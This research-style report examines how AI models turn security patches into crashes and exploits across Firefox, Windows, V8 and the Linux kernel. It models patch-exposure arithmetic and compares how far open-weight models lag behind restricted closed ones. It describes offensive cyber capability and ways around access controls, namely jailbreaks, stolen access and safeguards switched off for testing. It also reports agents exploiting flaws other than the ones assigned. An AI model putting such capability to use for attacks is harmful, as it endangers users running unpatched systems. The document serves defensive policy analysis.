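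*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a scenario in which defenders fail despite having enough patching capacity, because the number of attackers grows faster than defenders can find flaws. Defenders therefore need to get better at both finding and patching flaws, and early access to a model directly helps with only some of that work. In a 2026 Lawfare article, the group that coined the term "differential access" complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that there are better strategies than tiered access.

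### The head start as arithmetic

The examples below use invented inputs and are not forecasts. Suppose defenders get a model on day 0 and attackers get an equally capable one H days later. A fix ships on day f. The patch half-life is h days, so half of the unpatched machines install the fix every h days. When attackers get their model, the share of machines still unpatched is 2^(−(H−f)/h).

| Head start (H) | Fix ships (f) | Patch half-life (h) | Unpatched when attackers catch up |
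|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | Day 14 | 30 days | 9% |
| 120 days | Day 60 | 30 days | 25% |
| 120 days | Day 60 | 7 days | 0.3% |
| 120 days | After day 120 | Any | 100% |

If half of the remaining unpatched users install a fix every 30 days, each extra month of head start halves the share still exposed, but only for flaws that already have a fix. At that rate, shipping the fix 46 days sooner cuts the unpatched share from 25% to 9%. Getting users to install the fix faster cuts the share to almost nothing, even without the earlier release.

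This calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing before day H, but they can study the patch as soon as it comes out. If they have an exploit e days after the patch is released, the average machine is exposed for (h/ln 2) × 2^(−e/h) days. Here h/ln 2 is the average time a machine takes to install the patch, about 43 days when h is 30, and 2^(−e/h) is the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit is ready.

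With a 30-day half-life, an exploit that takes 30 days to build leaves the average machine exposed for about 22 days. An exploit that takes one day to build raises this to about 42 days. If AI also triples the number of patches, the average machine's total exposure across all flaws is about 127 days, nearly six times the original figure. Exposure can be even longer for open-source software. With Firefox's 19-day release gap, a one-day exploit adds another 18 days of exposure per flaw.

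Whether the extra exposure is worth accepting depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found themselves. Suppose that attackers who find a flaw first use it for 30 days before the vendor notices and ships a patch. Rescorla cites an estimate of about a month between attackers' discovery of a flaw and its disclosure. All machines are exposed for those 30 days, and each stays exposed until its owner installs the patch. If half of the remaining unpatched machines are patched every 30 days, owners take an average of 43 days to install it, which brings the total exposure to 73 days. An early fix that causes 42 days of exposure therefore reduces the total only if attackers would otherwise have found more than 42/73 of the flaws, or about 58%.

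| Patch half-life | Break-even chance if an exploit takes 30 days | Break-even chance if an exploit takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 67% | 82% |
| 30 days | 30% | 58% |
| 7 days | 1% | 23% |
| 1 day | Almost 0% | 2% |

At the rediscovery rates measured in 2017, extra patches would leave owners worse off if half of them took 30 days to update, even when exploits took a month to build. If half updated within seven days, extra patches were clearly worthwhile when exploits took a month. With one-day exploits, they help this faster group only if the chance of rediscovery is above 23%, slightly higher than the rate measured for Android. The case for early fixing therefore depends on AI having made rediscovery much more common, or on users updating within days.

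The release gap can cancel the advantage of quick updating. If users update with a half-life of one day and an exploit is ready 18 days before the update ships, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 62%. This assumes that the vendor would have rushed out an emergency fix for a flaw already under attack.

A head start covers several abilities, including finding flaws and turning patches into exploits, and attackers may not gain them all at once. Users are worst off when attackers can already turn patches into exploits but can't yet find the flaws themselves. Early patches then lead to earlier attacks, and restricting flaw-finding for longer doesn't protect machines that stay unpatched. The restriction works much better if it also keeps attackers from building exploits quickly, or if most machines have the fix before attackers can do so. Which case applies depends on measured patching half-lives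 and how far attackers' models actually lag behind developers' models.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

In practice, some machines stay unpatched much longer than the formula predicts. With a 30-day half-life, the formula leaves only one machine in a thousand unpatched after 300 days, but Lohn and Jackson note that some systems may never be able to install a patch. If 10% of machines are never patched, the 9% in the first example becomes 18%. With a one-day exploit, average exposure over the first year rises from 42 days to about 74, and the machines that are never patched account for nearly half of that.

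Attackers also ignore most flaws. A patch that nobody turns into an exploit creates no n-day window, however long users take to install it, so tripling the number of patches may add far less danger than calculated. The break-even table doesn't change if attackers would be just as selective with flaws they found themselves. But they may become less selective with patches as exploits get cheaper. In Ablon and Bogart's data, building an exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found a usable flaw. Attackers who have to pay for three weeks of expert work must choose carefully which patches to exploit, but if they only had to pay for a few hours of computing, they could try every patch that comes out.

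Days of exposure are also a poor measure of harm, because attackers choose their targets. Rescorla expected them to attack valuable machines first and the owners of those machines to patch fairly quickly, so average exposure would overstate the damage. AI may weaken that pattern. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, and that AI could remove this limit. A small water utility that takes six months to install a patch may have escaped attack so far mainly because no skilled attacker had time for it.

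## Experiments that turn patches into exploits

The danger from an early patch depends heavily on whether attackers need a month or a day to build an exploit from it. Researchers have been trying to automate this process since 2008. Their results are hard to compare because some studies count a crash as success while others require control of the machine, and because the studies give the exploit-building software very different amounts of help.

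### Two early experiments

The first public demonstration used no AI model. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tested software that builds exploits from patches, using patches for five flaws in Microsoft programs. Many patches fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous input. The software compared the compiled program before and after the patch, found the new check and calculated an input that would fail it. Such an input will often trigger the flaw in the unpatched version. The method worked for all five flaws, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no public exploit for three of them.

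They counted any input that made a program behave unsafely as an exploit. One of the five exploits let an outsider read files that a web server was supposed to hide, and another froze the whole computer. The other three at first only crashed a program, and taking control of the program required repeated attempts. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security firm Errata Security, objected that this was not what people mean by a working exploit, and that the software had automated only one part of the job, usually an easy one.

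Errata Security also thought that experts could already build exploits quickly. For a major new flaw, the firm thought somebody quite likely had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch. The firm itself built such exploits a couple of times a month. If that was right, exploits for ordinary flaws took longer mainly because few people could build them and those people had higher priorities. Automation would then matter most for the flaws that experts used to ignore.

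Brumley and colleagues worried about how Microsoft distributed its updates. About 24 hours passed before 80% of computers had even checked for a new patch, so an attacker who received it early could attack computers that didn't have it yet. The researchers suggested encrypting patches before sending them out, then publishing a short key once most computers had the file. That would not protect offline computers or open-source software, whose fixes are public anyway.

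Their method worked only when the patch added a check on input, so it could not handle a fix that just allocated more memory, for example. AI models can now work from other kinds of patches too, and the best of them can also turn a crash into control of the machine.

The best-known early test of an AI model is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built an agent, meaning a model that can run commands, read the results and try again, and gave it 15 publicly disclosed flaws. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model and up to five attempts at each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of them (87%). About 40% of individual attempts succeeded, at a cost of roughly $8.80 per success. The nine other models they tried, eight of them open-source, exploited none.

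GPT-4 worked from descriptions in the CVE catalogue, not patches. When the researchers took the descriptions away, it exploited only one of the 15 flaws. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found help beyond the descriptions. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) disputed the conclusions and pointed out that most of the flaws were familiar kinds of web software flaws. These are generally much easier to exploit than flaws in a browser engine or an operating system.

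Newer experiments have made both parts of the 2024 result out of date. Several models can now work on browsers and operating systems, and the strongest often find a usable flaw without being given a description of it.

### From a patch to a crash

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on devices from cloud servers to phones, is a much harder target. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (February 2026) gave an agent 100 kernel patches and asked it to crash the kernel version from just before each fix. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, could read the kernel's source code and test its ideas on a virtual machine, but had no internet access.

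The agent produced a proof of concept for 56 of the 100 flaws in one run and 52 in another. Rerunning the failures until nothing new worked brought the total to 64. An average attempt took 19 minutes and cost about $4. On an older set of kernel flaws, the agent took 17 minutes per success, compared with almost 12 hours for the best conventional tool, which steers automated testing towards the patched code.

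The agent triggered 29% of race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in the wrong way, compared with 64% of other flaws. It also misread patches. In one case, the flaw damaged an object that neither the code change nor the accompanying note mentioned, and the agent worked on the wrong object. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws on which the agent failed in every version of the experiment, and attributed eight of the failures to a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

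Developers attach a short commit message to each change, and in 87 of the 100 messages they acknowledged that the change fixed a bug someone could trigger. Without the messages, the success rate fell from 56% to 39%, so attackers learn a good deal from what developers write about a fix, as well as from the fix itself. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which describes another system for generating PoCs from patches, reports that the fixing commit is often the only information available.

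All 100 flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrated attacks on the kernel, whereas an attacker who picked kernel patches at random would waste time on many that fix no exploitable flaw. Pu and colleagues also stopped once they had triggered a crash, so their experiment does not show how many of the 64 PoCs an agent could have developed into exploits.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

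Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested both steps in June 2026. For each of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave a model the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two ready-made copies of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. The model had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. A PoC counted only if it crashed the old copy and not the new one.

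They then gave each model its own fastest PoC and asked for an exploit. To succeed, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that code running in the engine should not be able to reach, and again work only on the old copy. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each stage, with a fixed limit on how much text it could process and produce.

The Windows test covered 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, later than anything in the models' training data. The models had no source code. They received the compiled files from before and after the patch, Microsoft's public advisory, and the output of standard tools that reconstruct code and list changed functions. They worked on a live Windows Server machine as a user with few privileges. A PoC had to crash the machine, and a full exploit had to give that user complete control of it.

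| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the Firefox engine (18 patches) | 14 | 11 | 12 minutes |
| Exploit the Firefox engine | 8 | 2 | Just under an hour |
| Crash Windows (21 patches) | 18 | 15 | 31 minutes |
| Take full control of Windows | 8 | 0 | Not reported |

Opus 4.8 was publicly available, though Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the test. It was not far behind Mythos Preview at producing crashes, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had produced only two on Firefox. Opus 4.8 fell further behind at the second step, building exploits. Two other public Claude models built one Firefox exploit each. No public model took control of Windows, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

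Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 attempts on each of the 18 Firefox patches, it produced a PoC every time for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. An attacker with a weaker model might still produce a PoC by paying for more attempts, at least if it only has to cause a crash.

The 18 Windows PoCs cost about $2,200 in total and were finished within six hours. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 13 of its 14 PoCs within 40 minutes and all eight exploits within about 12 hours. These times are based on the fastest successful attempt on each flaw, and they appear to apply only if the attempts run in parallel. Someone working through the patches one after another would need longer.

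If an attacker had used the same model on the day Mozilla published the fix, the first exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the repaired Firefox 148 shipped. Xiao and colleagues ran the experiment retrospectively, using only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. They also told the model which change fixed a security flaw and how serious Mozilla thought the flaw was. An attacker watching the repository would first have to find that change among ordinary development work, though Mozilla's regression tests would then help.

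Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and organisations can use these ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, causing a crash each time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ratings, which Microsoft designed with human attackers in mind, may have to change. The crashes are weak evidence for this, because a flaw can be easy to trigger and still hard to exploit. More worryingly, Mythos Preview took full control of the machine through a flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

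They also write that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. That claim goes further than their results, because more than half the patches at each target yielded no exploit. But an attacker who already has a way into a company's network may need only one exploit to take over its servers, and two months of Windows patches yielded eight, an average of four a month, from one category of flaw.

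### How much the patch itself helps

A model that exploits a flaw after reading the patch might have found the flaw anyway, in which case withholding the patch would not have protected anyone. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) includes a comparison that addresses this. Its benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, contains 100 real flaws in 53 open-source projects. The researchers gave the agents only compiled programs from before and after the fix, with no source code, advisory or description of the flaw.

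The median update changed more than 1,000 lines of source code across about 30 files, so the agents had to work out which changes mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still triggered 88 of the flaws and exploited 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, triggered 64 and exploited none. An average GPT-5.6 attempt took about two hours and cost $28.

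For 20 of the tasks, the researchers also ran GPT-5.6 without the patched program.

| What GPT-5.6 received | Flaws triggered (of 20) | Flaws exploited (of 20) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 11 | 2 | $36.59 |
| Old and patched versions | 18 | 5 | $31.42 |

The patch clearly helped the agent find and trigger the flaws. For exploits, the difference is only three tasks, which could be luck. The records of successful attempts are better evidence. In 17 of the 26 successful exploits across all three models, the agent found the flaw it used through the patch. In another seven, the patch influenced the search less directly. Several times, GPT-5.6 decided that the patched flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old version.

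In the top row of the table, GPT-5.6 found and triggered 11 of 20 flaws without a patch. By comparison, the 2017 studies mostly put rediscovery between about 6% and 22%. The GPT-5.6 figure is probably far above the rate for a typical flaw, because automated testing had first found many of the benchmark's flaws and the agent had only one fairly small program to search each time. Still, the result supports the view that capable models will find many flaws without a patch, which favours fixing them early.

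More information did not always improve the results. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 produced 12 exploits without a written description of the flaw and 10 with one. The patched program presumably already contained most of the useful information in the description. More reasoning made a much bigger difference. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 produced five exploits at its highest reasoning setting and none with reasoning turned off, though each attempt at the highest setting cost 13 times as much.

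### Protected software

Modern software has built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Some scramble the layout of memory so an attacker can't predict where anything is, and others confine the damage to a small area called a sandbox. Many experiments run with some of these protections switched off.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) left them on. Brumley also led the 2008 study. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge, and gives the agent the source code and the patch, including any regression test. It records progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley tested nine models and gave each one three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

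All nine models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw, which mostly requires reading the patch. The eight public models were less successful at the later steps. The best of them, GPT-5.5, triggered 27 flaws in the main test but got past V8's sandbox on only two. It never ran its own code in that test, though it did once in a separate test that used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws and ran its own code on 18, at an average cost of about $204 per attempt. In one case it carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complicated.

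*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post about the same benchmark, reports 21 successes for Mythos Preview instead of 18. The higher count includes results from a second version of the test, in which the software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. Adding these results doubled the number of attempts at each flaw.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents an input that triggered the flaw and normally withheld the patch. Their results therefore measure how well a model turns a crash into an exploit, and are little evidence of how well it reads patches. The benchmark is much larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. OpenAI later reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on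 this benchmark, almost twice the 13% that Wang and colleagues found. The results probably differ because OpenAI ran or scored the test differently.

The researchers then switched on standard protections and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Wijayadi and colleagues saw an even steeper drop when they took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with common protections. The model still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. They did not rerun the unprotected versions for comparison, so some of that drop may be due to chance or technical failures.

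| Experiment | Best model's exploits | Share of flaws | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | 8 of 18 | 44% | Engine alone, outside the browser |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 8 of 21 | 38% | Live system, attacker already logged in |
| Lee and Brumley | 18 of 41 | 44% | Engine alone, protections on |
| Wang and colleagues | 157 of 898 | 17% | No patch, protections off |
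| Wijayadi and colleagues | 20 of 100 | 20% | Compiled programs, some protections off |

The first three rows are all for Mythos Preview, which produced roughly four exploits for every ten patches. The exposure calculations above assume that attackers exploit every patch. With a 30-day patch half-life, a one-day exploit left the average machine exposed for 42 days. If attackers exploit only four patches in ten and never exploit the rest, the average falls to about 17 days per patch, which is still a lot when vendors ship hundreds of patches a month.

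Mythos Preview's lead over publicly available models varied by benchmark. On ExploitBench, it beat GPT-5.5 by 18 flaws to none in the main test. On ExploitGym, it led by 157 to 120, but GPT-5.5 exploited more Linux kernel flaws, 22 to 12. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore withheld a large advantage in exploiting hardened browser engines but perhaps none in exploiting the kernel, except to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards limited what the public could do with GPT-5.5.

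Agents on ExploitGym sometimes exploited a different flaw from the one the researchers had supplied. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 tasks in which it took control of the target, and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times. Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw in nearby code, and occasionally it abandoned the original as hopeless and searched elsewhere. A patch for a minor flaw may therefore lead an attacker to a serious one nearby.

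### From the laboratory to an attack

A working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine does not give an attacker control of the victim's computer. Xiao and colleagues ran the engine as a separate program, without the rest of the browser. Browsers add protections around the engine, and an attacker normally needs a second flaw to escape them. Cheng and colleagues compare running code in the whole V8 process, the top result on ExploitBench, to taking over a single browser tab. That would endanger a bank account open in the tab, but the attacker still couldn't read every file on the machine.

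The Windows exploits, by contrast, give full control of the machine, but only to someone who can already run programs on it as an ordinary user. An attacker might get that access with a stolen password or a malicious attachment. None of the 21 flaws would let a stranger break in over the internet, so the results provide little evidence about how quickly a model could build that kind of exploit.

Another difference is that researchers tested the public models with safeguards off, to learn what the models could do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and the filters blocked it before its first action in 88% of cases. They did not try to get around the filters. The published success rates apply to people who have approved access, a jailbreak, a stolen copy or a model without effective safeguards. The experiment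 with an open-weight model on Firefox suggests that the last group is growing.

Anthropic designed, ran and graded the Firefox and Windows tests itself. It had reasons to want striking results, because it had restricted Mythos Preview over these abilities and it sells access to the model. Its graders reran the Windows exploits on fresh machines and checked for cheating, but an AI model did part of the grading.

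The two academic benchmarks are a partial check. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. It also ran the model on ExploitGym, where the conditions were less equal. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. A Claude model alone judged whether Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw, whereas the other companies' models had two judges. In a sample that human experts checked, the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that used some other flaw. That error rate wouldn't erase Mythos Preview's lead over most of the models, but it could slightly narrow the gap with GPT-5.5.

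*CyberBinGym* is better evidence on this point because its authors all work at universities and tested models from three companies. They found the same pattern as Anthropic: the strongest models could produce a crash from most patches but a working exploit from fewer than half.

Some features of the experiments make the models look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues stopped most attempts after two hours, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks at a steady rate when they let it run for six. A determined attacker can also retry, and GPT-5.6's exploit rate rose from 12% to 25% when Wijayadi and colleagues gave it three chances at each of 20 tasks instead of one. Attackers can use specialist tools and combine several models, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 often solved different tasks on ExploitGym. Skilled attackers could finish a model's partial exploit by hand.

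Other features of the experiments make the models look stronger. The researchers supplied the right version of the program, a place to test it and a reliable signal of success. An attacker may not know exactly which version the victim runs. Lee and Brumley required an exploit to work several times with different memory contents, but always on the same version of V8. They did not measure whether it would work if the attacker didn't know the version, or how much effort it would take to add a useful payload and hide it from security software. They warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks.

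Models may also succeed on old flaws because their training data included public write-ups of them. Pu and colleagues checked for this by comparing flaws fixed before and after their model's training data ended. The model succeeded on 59% of the earlier flaws and 52% of the later ones, a difference small enough to be chance. All the Windows flaws were too recent to be in the training data of Anthropic's models, so prior exposure can't explain those results.

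None of the experiments timed a whole attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and money. A criminal group that already breaks into companies has people for that work and may have lacked only the exploit. Saving several weeks of expert work could let such a group attack almost that much sooner. A newcomer who spends $2,000 on computing to produce the same exploit still has to learn the other steps, or get a model to do them.

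## How long a restriction keeps the ability from attackers

Restricting a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, protects users much less once an open-weight model can do the same work. Attackers can't join Project Glasswing, but they can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Researchers estimate defenders' head start mainly by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

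### Measuring the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. Its testers took a new open-weight model, found an older closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates. The comparison covers two kinds of test.

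One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. They range from tasks suited to someone like a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks that normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other kind, a cyber range, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

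The strongest open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so it was four months behind. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

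GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the range and then got stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. AISI gives this result less weight than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

The estimate may be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and attackers have good reason to make that effort. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, reports that a good harness, the software through which a model uses its tools, closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Claude Opus at finding bugs. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either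 Opus model, so an attacker on a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and reached a similar answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, the best model in February, and its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by four months in cyber and six months overall. But it was still far behind Mythos Preview, the best model in April. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

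Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. On that index, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch estimated in October 2025. Open-weight models therefore seem to have fallen slightly further behind in general ability while catching up in hacking, though the methods differ too much for this to mean much. A general index could still easily mislead defenders, because developers can train a model specifically for security work. Z.ai did this with its next model, GLM-5.3, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

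### Catching up with Mythos

GLM-5.2 had matched only closed models from before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Kimi K3 still trailed the strongest closed models when Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, with the weights due later that month. According to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model beat GLM-5.2 but did not run its own code, the top result on ExploitBench, for any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models did so for 20 on average. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the range once in ten attempts, so an attacker who kept trying might already have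 been able to use it against a small, weakly defended network.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic security knowledge. That fits GLM-5.2's longer lag on the range.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and experts disagree about how close it came to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". But in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's cyber index. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

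Both can be right because Barry's index is an aggregate score, whereas Fasano and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether a model can build a complete exploit without help. The model's average score doesn't matter to an attacker who has one working exploit. A head start on a particular skill can therefore end while the closed model is still better overall.

AISI's newer comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), tests Moonshot's latest open-weight model against the model that Glasswing members received in June. It uses three new ranges with stronger security. One is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI,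 *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they give reason to doubt that Mythos 5 had much of a lead.

| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI short tasks | Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI range | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
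| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI cyber score | Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August | Epoch cyber index | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | AISI's new ranges | Mythos 5, June | 4–5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Even so, the best model that anyone can download is now far more dangerous.

### An open-weight model against Firefox

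Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a harder and more realistic task than Anthropic's Firefox test. The model had to attack the whole browser, not just the JavaScript engine, with a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

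*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, describes the set-up. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information public by that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that weren't yet in the released version and gave it no further help. Mozilla publishes such fixes with descriptions that make them look like ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. It also had to choose the useful ones and plan the attack itself.

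It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October: 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. Mozilla replaced these versions after a little under a week on average, so an attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days before the next version came out, and longer against users who were slow to install it.

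In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the target file. The model diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until opening a web page was enough to reach the file.

On the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes to get past Firefox's protections and reach the file. These attacks therefore combined an n-day with a zero-day, so they are only partly evidence of what attackers can learn from patches. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but haven't established whether any would still work.

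GLM-5.3 found the unpublished flaw again in every attempt. This is some of the best evidence so far on rediscovery, but one flaw and one model aren't enough for a new estimate of how often flaws in general are rediscovered. Still, if a freely available model keeps finding the same flaw, attackers running that model would probably find it too, so leaving it unfixed would have been unwise.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what Ament and colleagues spent. Their research on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in model fees, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to build a similar environment but could reuse it for each new version. Someone attacking the current browser presumably wouldn't need the parts that kept the model from seeing later information. A well-funded criminal group could afford this, but the "unsophisticated hacker with limited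 resources" whom the researchers wanted to imitate probably couldn't, unless someone shared a working set-up.

Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, without success. Better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked, so they don't conclude that Chrome is safer. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, whose weights came out within a week of their post. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that GLM-5.3 could successfully attack every well-protected program.

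### About five months

The head start lasted about five months for the ability to build a working Firefox exploit from public fixes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, a little under five months later. The earliest Firefox version in Epoch's experiment was current on 17 September, a little over five months after the announcement.

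GLM-5.3 became available to download around day 145 of the restriction, which would leave time to patch most machines running software that updates quickly. Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw on the first day and the vendor shipped a fix on day 60. With a patch half-life of 30 days, meaning that half of the remaining unpatched machines get the fix every 30 days, about 14% of machines would still lack it on day 145. With the half-life of about 100 days in Lohn and Jackson's data, 55% would still lack it.

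The head start may have been longer for Chrome and shorter over some attackers. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, which would have cut the head start over them to at most a little more than three weeks. Anyone who found a reliable jailbreak for a public closed model could also have had strong help writing exploits before August.

Lag estimates can also mislead because they count from release dates. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models may therefore be much further ahead than public comparisons suggest. That extra lead doesn't help a browser maker that can't use those models, so a developer that cares about the head start should probably give defenders access while it is still testing.

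Lambert (2026) doubts that the delay mattered much. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he defends his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing risks rather than a new kind of disaster. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. By the end of October, after a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

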